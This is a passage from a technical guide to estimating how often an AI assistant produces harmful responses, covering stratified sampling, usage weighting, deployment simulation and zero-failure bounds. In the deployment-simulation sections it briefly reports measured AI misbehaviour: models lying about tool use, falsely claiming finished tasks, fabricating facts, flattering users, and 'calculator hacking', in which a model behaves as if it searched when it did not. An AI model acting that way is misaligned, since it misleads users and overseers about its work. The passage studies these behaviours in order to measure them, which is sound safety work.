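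The next step is to merge cells with similar expected rates. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, work out what stratification gains over a simple random sample of the same size when each stratum gets tests in proportion to its weight:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{simple}} - \mathrm{Var}_{\text{stratified}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} W_h\,(p_h - p)^2$$

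If all strata have the same rate, merging them doesn't make the overall estimate less precise. For rare harms, merging loses very little precision even when the rates differ a lot. In the invented assistant, the three language strata reduce the variance by only 0.04%, because nearly every response in every stratum is harmless. Unless the developer divides its tests unequally among the strata, the main reason to keep them apart is to make a claim about each one.

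A merged stratum supports a claim only about its average harm rate. Suppose it holds five equally common languages, four with a harm rate of 0.0002 and one with a rate of 0.004. The average is 0.00096, just under a limit of 0.001, even though one language has four times the limit. Proportional sampling gives that language 599 of the 2,995 tests, which is enough for a 91% chance of at least one harmful response in that language. A tester who records the language of every response may therefore see some evidence of the problem.

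Similar failure rates don't justify merging two strata when one group faces much more severe harm. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports a consistent safety gap for highly vulnerable users across the models and domains it covers. Messages with signs of psychosis or mania make up only 0.01% of all messages, so they barely affect the overall rate. A separate stratum of 2,995 such messages would use a tenth of the budget, and the developer would have to search about 30 million logged messages to find them. Even 300 would be worth testing, because 300 good answers with no failures would put the failure rate below 1%.

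### Balancing the totals without filling every cell

A balanced partial design tests only some cells, chosen so that every level of each dimension is paired with every level of every other dimension. Ten languages and eight applications make 80 pairs, so the tester needs at least 80 cells. Eighty are enough if each move to the next language or application in the grid is also a move to the next user group and the next modality. With 375 tests per cell, each language gets 3,000 tests and each application 3,750.

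The design leaves 880 cells untested, so it could miss a danger that arises only when three characteristics coincide, such as a teenager speaking Telugu to a companion app. Starting the rotation at a random user group and modality gives every cell a one-in-twelve chance of selection. Without that step, most cells could never be selected, and the sample would provide no information about them. The raw failure rate for Telugu also differs from the rate Telugu speakers face, because the design tests every application equally often, regardless of how much people use it.

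Raking reweights a sample after the tester has drawn it. Suppose the developer knows that 80% of use is in English and that 10% is spoken, but not how much is spoken English. In a sample of 1,000 responses, 60% are in English and 30% are spoken. The tester first scales the English and non-English responses to totals of 800 and 200, which leaves the modality totals wrong. The tester then scales the typed and spoken responses to 900 and 100, which shifts the language totals slightly. Repeating the two steps makes both sets of totals match the known shares.

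| Cell | Responses in the sample | Weighted total after raking |
|---|---|---|
| English, typed | 500 | 750 |
| English, spoken | 100 | 50 |
| Other languages, typed | 200 | 150 |
| Other languages, spoken | 200 | 50 |

Each typed English response now counts as 1.5 responses, and each spoken response in another language as 0.25. The totals for language and for speech are correct, but the link between the two still comes from the sample. Spoken use in other languages could be 8% of all use instead of 5% without changing either set of totals. In that case, if harm is concentrated there, the raked estimate will be too low.

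### A stratum for everything else

The strata must cover the whole target population, so a list of named groups needs a final stratum for everything else. If the named strata cover 97% of use and nobody tests the rest, the overall harm rate could be as high as 3% even if no harm occurs in the named strata.

Gaps between strata are easy to create by accident. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics*, examined a pool of 2,000 sentences in five languages, collected to test a dictionary that scores text for signs of grievance. Half the sentences were supposed to be high-scoring and half random, but every "random" sentence scored below 0.05 and every high-scoring one at least 0.30, so the pool contained nothing in between. No weighting of the two halves can fill that gap. For claims about the population, Tian and Rizoiu use a separate random sample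 that they drew before scoring anything.

The table shows how the developer might use its ten strata. The tester puts each response in the first stratum that fits, so the strata don't overlap.

| Order | Stratum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Messages with signs of a mental-health crisis | Severe harm, tiny group |
| 2 | Users under 18 | Severe harm |
| 3 | Agents that operate a computer | Harm through actions |
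| 4 | Speech, low-resource languages | Language and modality probably interact |
| 5 | Speech, other languages | Similar expected rates |
| 6 | Images | Different grading |
| 7 | Typed chat, English | Largest group |
| 8 | Typed chat, other well-resourced languages | Similar expected rates |
| 9 | Typed chat, low-resource languages | High expected rate |
| 10 | Everything else | Completes the partition |

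The order affects what each result means. For example, stratum 7 excludes English-speaking teenagers, so its harm rate is not the rate for all typed English.

### Strata built from a risk score

A tester can also form strata from ranges of a risk score rather than from named groups, using a model that needs little compute to score every response in the log. Suppose 1% of the assistant's responses score high and include 90% of the harmful ones. The harm rate among them is then about 0.0095, and 3,000 tests there would find about 28 harmful responses, compared with three in a simple random sample of 30,000. The other 27,000 tests, run on low-scoring responses, would probably find none. That would only show that the harm rate among low-scoring responses is below 0.00011, which is about the true rate for all use, so ruling out harm there would still take many more tests.

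Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much such strata help when people grade a quarter of a pool. On three sets of human preferences between responses, the mean squared error was 7 to 62% higher without score strata than with ten score ranges per group. The advantage disappeared when they shuffled the scores, so it came from the information in the scores and not from dividing the pool.

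Using the score to decide where to test less is riskier. Liu and colleagues also gave fewer labels to strata whose scores implied little variation. Across 19 question-answering systems, this rule changed the error by anywhere from a 49.5% fall to a 71.7% rise. In the worst case, it cut the top stratum from 25 labels to five because the answers there had scores close to 1, although human annotators had accepted only 77% of them.

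Stratifying by a score can even do worse than not stratifying. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) estimated the accuracy of models that classify program code, using 200 tests at a time. For recognising code fragments that do the same thing, simple random sampling had a typical error of 0.025, while strata based on the model's confidence, with Neyman allocation, had an error of 0.047. The same method reached 0.019 with a score based on how far an input lay from the training examples, as did a method that spread the strata evenly over the confidence scores. The models in these tests failed often, so the figures may not carry over to harms as rare as the assistant's.

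In 1959, Tore Dalenius and Joseph Hodges published the classical rule for placing stratum boundaries. The tester divides the range of scores into many narrow classes, counts the responses in each and takes the square root of each count. The tester then places the boundaries so that each stratum has an equal share of the sum of the square roots.

In a hypothetical set of 5,600 responses scored from 0 to 1, the first tenth of the range holds 3,600 responses, the second 900, the third 400 and each of the other seven 100. The square roots of these counts are 60, 30, 20 and seven 10s, which add up to 180. Each of three strata should cover a third of that total, so the boundaries fall where the running total reaches 60 and 120, at scores of 0.1 and 0.4. The strata hold 3,600, 1,400 and 600 responses, and they get wider as responses become sparser toward the high end.

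If scores are evenly spread with density $f$ over a stratum of width $d$, the stratum's weight is $W = fd$ and the standard deviation of its scores is $S = d/\sqrt{12}$. Then

$$W S = \frac{f d^2}{\sqrt{12}} = \frac{(d\sqrt{f})^2}{\sqrt{12}}$$

so equal steps in the total of $\sqrt{f}$ give every stratum about the same $WS$. When $WS$ is constant, as Kumar and Raj show, giving each stratum the same number of tests is as good as Neyman allocation.

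This reasoning treats the score as if it were the outcome. But harm is a yes-or-no outcome, and its spread within a stratum depends on the harm rate there, so the boundaries are only approximately optimal. They also depend on how many narrow classes the tester starts with, and *A Procedure for Stratification by an Extended Ekman Rule* notes that no theory gives the right number. The variance usually changes little near its minimum, so small errors in the boundaries increase it only slightly.

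The number of strata matters at least as much as their exact boundaries. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* stratifies questions by how much the meaning of a smaller model's answers varies. With five strata, the average error was 83.7 to 86.1% of the error from simple random sampling, depending on which of four rules set the boundaries. Under the best rule, it was 88.5% with two strata, 83.7% with five and 85.5% with eight. Liu and colleagues likewise found that dividing each of four task groups into ten score ranges created too many strata for 100 labels. Thirty of the 40 strata got only two labels each, and five ranges per group gave a smaller error.

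Score strata are harder to interpret than named groups. A Telugu speaker can't learn their own risk from a limit on the harm rate "among responses scoring above 0.4", and the meaning of that limit changes whenever the developer updates the scoring model. The scorer may also miss harm in some languages. Tian and Rizoiu's annotators found grievance-related content in 228 of the 1,000 sentences that the dictionary scored near zero, though much of it was slight or ambiguous. As a compromise, the developer can use score ranges within named groups. Three ranges in each of the assistant's three language strata make nine strata, and the developer can still report a rate for each language group.

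### When the tester has to guess the stratum

Logs seldom record everything needed to assign traffic to strata. A user may switch between English and Hindi within a conversation, so the tester needs a rule, such as going by the language of the latest message, or a separate stratum for mixed conversations. Many users never give their age. When other companies' software uses the model through a programming interface (API), the developer may see the requests without knowing what the product is or what happens to the answers. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) points out that system prompts, document retrieval and added safeguards all affect an application's safety. Two API customers with similar requests may therefore have very different harm rates. Unless a customer describes its product, its traffic belongs in the "everything else" stratum.

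Wrong guesses about users' ages make a dangerous stratum look safer. Suppose 5% of a million responses go to minors, and the harm rate is 0.002 for minors and 0.0001 for adults. An age-estimation system correctly labels 80% of the responses to minors, but also labels 5% of the responses to adults as going to minors.

| Group | Responses | Harmful responses | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual minors | 50,000 | 100 | 0.002 |
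| Actual adults | 950,000 | 95 | 0.0001 |
| Labelled as minors | 87,500 | 85 | 0.00097 |
| Labelled as adults | 912,500 | 110 | 0.00012 |

More than half of the responses labelled as going to minors actually go to adults. As a result, the rate for minors appears to be eight times the rate for adults, but the true ratio is twenty. The stratum labelled as minors also meets a limit of 0.001, although the rate for actual minors is twice that limit. The overall rate is still correct because every response has exactly one label and the weights are those of the labelled strata.

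If the developer knows how often its age estimates are wrong, it can solve two equations for the true harm rates among minors and adults. This requires measuring the errors on users of known age and assuming that, within each age group, the errors are unrelated to harm. That assumption fails if the minors mislabeled as adults also make the most dangerous requests. Without a reliable correction, the developer should claim only that the harm rate is low among users its system labels as minors.

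### Subgroups chosen after seeing the failures

Ordinary bounds are valid only if the tester defines each stratum without looking at the results. Suppose a test has 50 responses on each of 60 topics, and the true harm rate is 0.002 on every topic. The 3,000 responses will contain about six harmful ones, usually on five or six different topics. The developer labels those topics "known weaknesses" and reports the rest separately. The other 54 or so topics have about 2,700 responses and no failures, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.0011, just over half the true rate. Nearly every developer who did this would publish a false bound, instead of the one in twenty that 95% confidence allows.

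Picking out the worst topic misleads in the other direction. In about a quarter of such tests, at least one topic will have two or more harmful responses, an observed rate of at least 4%. The developer might then spend months fixing a topic that is no worse than the others.

*CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (2026), which is about estimating processor speed, warns that stratifying on the outcome itself makes the confidence interval overly optimistic. It recommends stratifying on earlier measurements instead. A developer can similarly use the previous model's failures to define strata for the next one.

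A pattern found after the test is still worth following up. The developer can define the suspect subgroup, draw a fresh random sample from it and calculate the bound from the new responses alone. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, similarly lets a tester use the variation seen in pilot data to decide how to divide the tests, but not the results of the final audit. *ProxyGuard* (2026) goes further by requiring the tester to register the stratum sizes and weights in advance and to keep the test sample independent of all development and release decisions.

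Testers can analyse a group they didn't use to stratify the sample, as long as its definition doesn't depend on the results. For example, if they recorded from the start whether each message was spoken, they can compare speech with typing afterwards, provided they would have reported the comparison whatever it showed.

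## Weighting strata by real use

So far, the invented assistant's usage weights have been known exactly, but a real developer has to measure them, and measurement errors distort the overall harm rate. Raising the low-resource share from 5% to 10% and lowering the English share by the same amount would increase the assistant's overall harm rate by 45% without any change in the model.

### Where usage weights come from

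A developer's own logs are the most direct source of weights, but outsiders can't see them and privacy rules limit who may read them inside the company. Some developers therefore use classifiers to sort the messages, then publish only the totals. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026. According to the Signals data dictionary, OpenAI samples 100,000 consumer messages a month, no human reads them, and OpenAI adds random noise to the totals so that they reveal very little about any single message. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) allows anyone to reuse the data with attribution, so an outside auditor can take weights from it.

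A sample of 100,000 messages gives precise weights only for large strata. A stratum with 5% of use supplies about 5,000 messages, enough to estimate its share to within about 0.14 percentage points. A stratum with 0.01% of use supplies about ten, and the count could easily be six or fourteen by chance, even before OpenAI adds noise. Signals also leaves out business accounts, users under 18 and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a tester who took weights from it would give too little weight to agents and none to minors.

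Published figures on language are coarser. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that over half of active adult users write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. OpenAI counts users rather than messages and assigns each user a single language, so someone who writes 60 messages in English and 40 in Hindi counts as an English user.

Task shares depend heavily on the platform. In a 2025 study of 1.58 million ChatGPT messages, described in the article *What ChatGPT Users Want*, 28.3% sought guidance, 28.1% help with writing and 21.3% information. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* classifies conversations by what Claude produced, most often explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens that passed through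 OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Programming accounted for around half of those tokens by November 2025.

Public collections of conversations can differ from the overall traffic of the products they came from. In *ShareChat* (2025), which collects conversations from five chatbots, 34.2% of requests to ChatGPT were for information, compared with 21.3% in OpenAI's own sample. Different classifiers may explain part of the gap. In *ShareChat*, the figure for Perplexity, a chatbot designed for search, was 63.3%. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns against treating any one collection as typical of AI use in general.

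Researchers can also ask users to donate their conversations, as *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) did in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Donors can describe themselves, which helps with strata for user groups, but their chats may be less sensitive than those of people who don't donate.

### Messages, conversations, users and tokens

The weights for a given week of use depend on what the tester counts. Suppose 50 of every 100 users of the assistant write in English and receive 64 responses each in a week, 30 write in other well-resourced languages and receive 20 each, and 20 write in low-resource languages and receive 10 each. Conversations in the three groups average 8, 10 and 5 responses, respectively. Responses average 300, 400 and 600 tokens, because models often split text in poorly served languages into more tokens.

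| Unit counted | English | Other well-resourced | Low-resource | Weighted harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.000105 |
| Conversations | 80% | 12% | 8% | 0.000132 |
| Tokens | 73% | 18% | 9% | 0.000145 |
| Users | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.000255 |

The last column applies each set of weights to the same three harm rates per response. Only the first row gives the share of all responses that are harmful. The last row gives the chance of harm when we pick a random user and then a random response to that user, so every user counts equally, however much they use the assistant. Either figure could support a sensible claim, but a developer who confuses them will be wrong by a factor of more than two. Token weights suit questions about computing costs and rarely fit a safety claim.

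How often people encounter harm also depends on how much they use the assistant. In a week, a user of a low-resource language can expect 0.01 harmful responses and an English user 0.0032. The low-resource user's risk is twenty times as high per response but only about three times as high per week, because English users receive more responses.

A stratum's share of real use can depend on whether we count conversations, tokens, users or messages. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, 9% of work conversations produce explanations, but a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many tokens as the median work conversation. Explanations therefore account for roughly 2% of work tokens, if the mean token counts have the same ratio as the medians. Conversations that build apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation. OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day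 six months after signing up, so new users can make up a larger share of users than of messages.

A person's occupation is a poor guide to what they ask for. Managers make up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey, but management tasks make up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes this gap to managers using Claude for other kinds of work. A tester who wants a stratum for managers therefore can't weight it by the share of management tasks.

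A sample drawn only from Monday to Friday would give personal use too little weight, because its share of Claude conversations rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

### How often and how badly

Usage weights tell us how often harm happens. A developer who wants to know how much damage it does needs severity weights as well:

$$\text{expected damage per response} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_h\,p_h\,s_h$$

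where $s_h$ is the average damage from a harmful response in stratum $h$, on a scale that the developer chooses.

Suppose a million responses include 100 insults, each with severity 1, and two pieces of dangerous medical advice, each with severity 500. The harm rate is 102 per million, and the medical advice causes 91% of the total damage of 1,100. Halving the number of insults would cut the harm rate by 49% but the damage by less than 5%.

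An auditor can check usage weights because they are counts, but reasonable people disagree about how to weight severity. If a tester doubles the usage weight of teenagers because harm to them is worse, the result is no longer a rate, and readers can't tell how much of it comes from the tester's judgement. It is better to report the harm rate first, then the damage under a stated severity scale. Testers can also run more tests in a stratum where harm is more severe, without changing its usage weight.

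### Prompts chosen for difficulty

Many published safety scores are not weighted by usage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports results on Production Benchmarks, a set of real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these benchmarks, like those on its tests of sensitive conversations, do not represent average traffic.

No single conversion factor would turn these scores into average rates. On the hard prompts, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content 16.9% of the time and disallowed sexual content 6.7% of the time. OpenAI researchers later measured rates of 13.7 and 110.2 per 100,000 responses in real traffic. The hard prompts overstated the violent content rate about 1,200-fold and the sexual content rate about 60-fold, which made violent content look more common than sexual content when it was less common in real traffic.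 The hard prompts produced no failures for non-violent wrongdoing, but the rate in real traffic was 11.4 per 100,000. The same system card divides its score for gender bias by 10 because the prompts for that test were about ten times as difficult as ordinary ones. Scaling scores this way requires evidence from real traffic for each type of harm.

The card also gives estimates from representative conversations. OpenAI predicted that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's responses would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000. It expected the real rate to be lower because other safeguards operate alongside the model, but the rate measured later was 63.4 per 100,000.

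### Simulating a deployment before it happens

Before release, a model has no usage log, but its predecessor does. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, published by OpenAI in June 2026) tested how well the predecessor's log can forecast the new model's harm rates. The method, deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from the old model's recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
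2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each category of misbehaviour and calculate the share of responses that fall into it. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real responses and compare.

The first step gives every message the same chance of selection, so each language and topic appears in proportion to its share of messages. This sets the weights without anyone having to define strata.

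The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before answering. They tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4, of which eleven concerned disallowed content or sensitive conversations and nine concerned conduct such as lying about tool use. They used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader.

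The sample covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API, as well as conversations with file attachments, which the researchers' software could not process. A forecast based on this sample does not cover a lawyer who uploads a contract or a company that builds its own product on the model, so anyone making a claim about all use has to account for these cases separately.

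Deployment simulation was better than the hard prompts at predicting whether a category would become more or less common. Across 27 comparisons (nine content categories in three releases), the simulation got the direction right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16. In 13 of the comparisons, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was right in 12 of these (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six errors on these large changes concerned extremism, where they produced no failures from any model and so could not predict a direction. On the other ten large changes, the simulation was right nine times and the hard prompts seven.

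It failed to beat a much simpler forecast, which is that the new model will behave like the old one. The researchers had registered in advance the hypothesis that simulation would win, using the score

$$-\frac{K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)}{N}$$

where $p$ is the forecast rate and $K$ the number of cases found in $N$ real responses. A lower score means that the forecast made the real count less surprising. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). It lost the most ground on two categories. One was fabricated facts, where it forecast 127 cases per 100,000 responses, GPT-5.2's rate had been 268 and the real rate was 322. The other was calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

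The simulation was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine. Grouping the categories this way favors the simulation in the first group, because a forecast of no change is always off by a factor of at least 1.5 there. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which categories will change.

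The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also only partly advance predictions. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before they looked at the outcomes. The simulation estimated rates better than the hard prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). However, they corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the results, so they do not count this as confirmation.

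OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. In the worst case, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been closer, off by a factor of about three.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own deployment. The model and the mix of prompts were the same as in real use, so any remaining error had to come from the test environment, such as tools that worked differently. Comparing this run with the one on GPT-5.2's prompts showed how much error the change in prompts caused. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.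 The old log therefore supplied reasonably good weights for releases a few months apart, and reproducing the model's working conditions was harder.

Agents make that problem worse because their actions depend on files and services that change. For about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools. This simulator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool use. A model asked to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

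Real conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of each conventional test set. But a uniform sample finds few rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling likely failures to measure rarer behaviour.

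### What outsiders can learn from old conversations

Outside auditors can run the same procedure on public conversations. WildChat contains a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues regenerated the last response in 100,000 of these chats with each of three newer models. The rates estimated this way were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. Predictions of which of two models would do better, based on the WildChat rates, were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

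Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and 19 categories. About 11-fold was the maximum error for 95% of the forecasts. OpenAI's graders can read a model's private reasoning, which most outsiders cannot. In the categories of misaligned conduct, the average error was 3.6-fold with access to the reasoning and 4.0-fold without it.

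In the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, WildChat's raw errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.6 unless the two figures average the errors differently, and a few extreme misses may account for most of the larger one. The collection is also a poor match for how people use agents. About two thirds of the chats in the sample have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

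A forecast that is off by a factor of two to four can still separate a common failure from a very rare one, but it can't support a claim that a failure rate is below a limit when the forecast is close to that limit. For example, if a forecast of 0.0001 is off by a factor of three, the true rate could be 0.0003. The validation also covers only OpenAI's models, and WildChat's users were talking to older versions of ChatGPT, so the errors for another company's product could be larger.

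### Correcting a sample with the wrong mix

Post-stratification can correct for a sample with the wrong mix of strata when the developer knows the true shares. The tester weights each result by its stratum's share of use divided by that stratum's share of the sample. This requires the true share of every stratum, whereas raking needs only the totals for each dimension.

If speakers of low-resource languages opt out of data collection more often than others, the assistant's sample of 30,000 will contain too few responses in those languages. The developer still knows how many responses it sent in each language.

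| Stratum | Tests | Share of sample | Share of use | Weight per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27,000 | 90% | 80% | 0.89 |
| Other well-resourced languages | 2,400 | 8% | 15% | 1.875 |
| Low-resource languages | 600 | 2% | 5% | 2.5 |

If the tester finds two harmful responses in English and one in a low-resource language, the raw rate is 3 in 30,000, or 0.0001. After weighting, the three count as 0.89 + 0.89 + 2.5 = 4.28 harmful responses, for a rate of 0.000143. The true rate is 0.000105, so the weighted estimate from this sample is too high. Over many samples, the weighted estimates average 0.000105 and the raw rates average 0.000073, which is 30% too low.

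OpenAI uses the same method in Signals. Changes in its logging caused some days to be oversampled and others undersampled, so it weights each message to make every day's share of the sample match its true share of the month's messages.

Weighting corrects for how many responses were sampled from each stratum, but it cannot make those responses representative of the stratum. Suppose half of the responses in low-resource languages go to people who opted out and so are missing from the sample, and the harm rate is 0.002 for them and 0.001 for everyone else. The stratum's true rate is then 0.0015, but the weighted estimate will still use 0.001.

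### The price of uneven weights

Uneven weights usually make an estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted results can move it a long way. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple measure of this loss:

$$\text{Kish's factor} = \frac{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^2}{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\right)^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of test $i$. If every result has the same variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$, while an unweighted average of $n$ results has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Kish's factor is the ratio of the first variance to the second. It equals 1 when all weights are equal and grows as they become more unequal. Dividing the number of tests by this factor gives the effective sample size.

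For the sample above, the factor is 1.12, so the 30,000 tests should be equivalent to about 26,800. No weight in Signals exceeds 1.5, so if the weights average 1, the factor cannot exceed 1.5 either. It is probably much lower, since OpenAI describes the effect of the weighting as minor.

The assumption of equal variances fails for rare harms, because a stratum with twenty times the harm rate has about twenty times the variance. The next table compares Kish's factor with the true loss of precision, calculated from the assistant's known harm rates. Both columns use a simple random sample of 30,000 as the baseline.

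| Tests in English, other well-resourced and low-resource languages | Kish's factor | True variance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 27,000, 2,400 and 600 | 1.12 | 1.80 |
| 10,000 each | 2.00 | 1.05 |

The first sample is much worse than a simple random sample, although it looks efficient, because it has few tests in the stratum where the measured harm rate varies most from one sample to the next. The second loses almost no precision, although it seems to waste half the tests, because the extra low-resource tests make up for the missing English ones. Kish's factor is a useful warning when harm is mostly unrelated to the weights. When the two are related, the tester should use the stratified variance formula, with harm rates from an earlier model if the new counts are too small.

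### When usage changes

A claim weighted by last month's use can become false when the mix of use shifts, even if the model stays the same. If the harm rate within each stratum hasn't changed, the developer can update the claim without new tests by applying new weights to the old rates.

Suppose the limit on the assistant's overall rate is 0.0002. Each percentage point of use that moves from English to low-resource languages adds 0.0000095 to that rate. The assistant will therefore reach its limit when low-resource languages grow from 5% to 15% of use. A developer could publish the 15% threshold with its claim and check the language shares every month.

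Publishing the rate for each stratum would also let customers calculate their own risk. A company whose users write 30% of their prompts in English, 20% in other well-resourced languages and 50% in low-resource ones would face a rate of 0.000535, about five times the advertised average.

The uncertainty also needs recalculating. If a stratum's weight triples, so does its contribution to the standard error, and a sample that was large enough when a language had little weight may be too small once it has more.

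Usage can shift quickly. OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2025) reports that programming grew from 11% to around 50% of all tokens between May and November 2025. On Claude.ai, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic to 19% in three months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. OpenAI reports that Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the largest proportional gains in share since July 2023 among languages with at least a million ChatGPT users. Burmese is one of the five languages in which Shah and colleagues found models most prone to agree with users, so growth in Burmese use may raise the overall rate of that failure.

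New weights do not help when the rates inside the strata change. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Part of this variation came from updates to the system prompt and other adjustments, whose effects they could not cleanly separate from changes in what users asked. They suggest drawing prompts from the most recent traffic.

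Recent data can also mislead, because a short window may catch an unusual week. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions to Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A tester who based weights on that week would count tax advice far too heavily for the rest of the year. It is safer to sample whole weeks, compare them with the same season a year earlier, and state the period the weights describe.

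A new feature is harder to handle than a shift between existing strata. If the assistant gains a voice mode, the old log contains no spoken requests, so the developer has neither a weight nor a harm rate for them. The developer can guess the weight from a limited trial, but needs new tests to measure the harm rate.

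## How many tests one stratum needs

Logs can supply the usage weights, but the harm rate inside a stratum has to come from tests, and rare harms require many of them. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 English responses are harmful, the developer needs at least 29,956 tests with no harmful responses, which is almost the whole budget of 30,000.

### When no test fails

If a stratum's harm rate is $p$, each independent test has probability $1-p$ of being clean, and all $n$ tests are clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The zero-failure bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

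$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Any higher rate would make a clean result less likely. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = -2.996$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical article about studies in which nothing had gone wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule for more than 30 cases and urges surgeons to remember it whenever a colleague reports a complication rate of zero. At 30 cases, the rule gives a limit of 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%, and the difference soon becomes negligible as the number of cases grows.

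Published safety tests are small by this standard. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviews eight test sets, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A run with no failures on all 2,100 puts the harm rate on such prompts below 1 in 701. For AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, a run with no failures only puts the rate below 1 in 174. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 such requests would still pass every AdvBench prompt 59% of the time.

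### When some tests fail

The same reasoning works when there are failures. If $x$ of the $n$ responses are harmful, the upper limit is the rate at which a result this good or better would have only a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k} = 0.05$$

This is the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934. With $x = 0$ it reduces to the zero-failure bound. The table shows how many tests the developer needs for a given limit.

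| Harmful responses found | Tests for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Tests for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 6,290 | about 63,000 |

One failure raises the limit by 58%. With 30,000 tests, the limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6,300, and a second failure raises it to 1 in 4,800. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* shows similar jumps for a single prompt, where the interval narrows as clean responses accumulate and shifts abruptly upwards each time a harmful one appears.

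That paper uses two-sided intervals, which split the permitted error between a lower and an upper limit. At 95% confidence, the upper limit after a run with no failures is about $3.7/n$ instead of the one-sided $3/n$, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 36,887 tests. Two developers' limits are directly comparable only if both used the same kind of interval.

The table applies only if the developer fixes the number of tests in advance. A developer who plans 29,956 tests, extends the run to 47,400 after one failure, and extends it again to 63,000 after a second has given the model three chances to pass. If the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the model will pass at one of the three stages 9.4% of the time, almost double the 5% that the developer would report.

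### A safe model can fail the test

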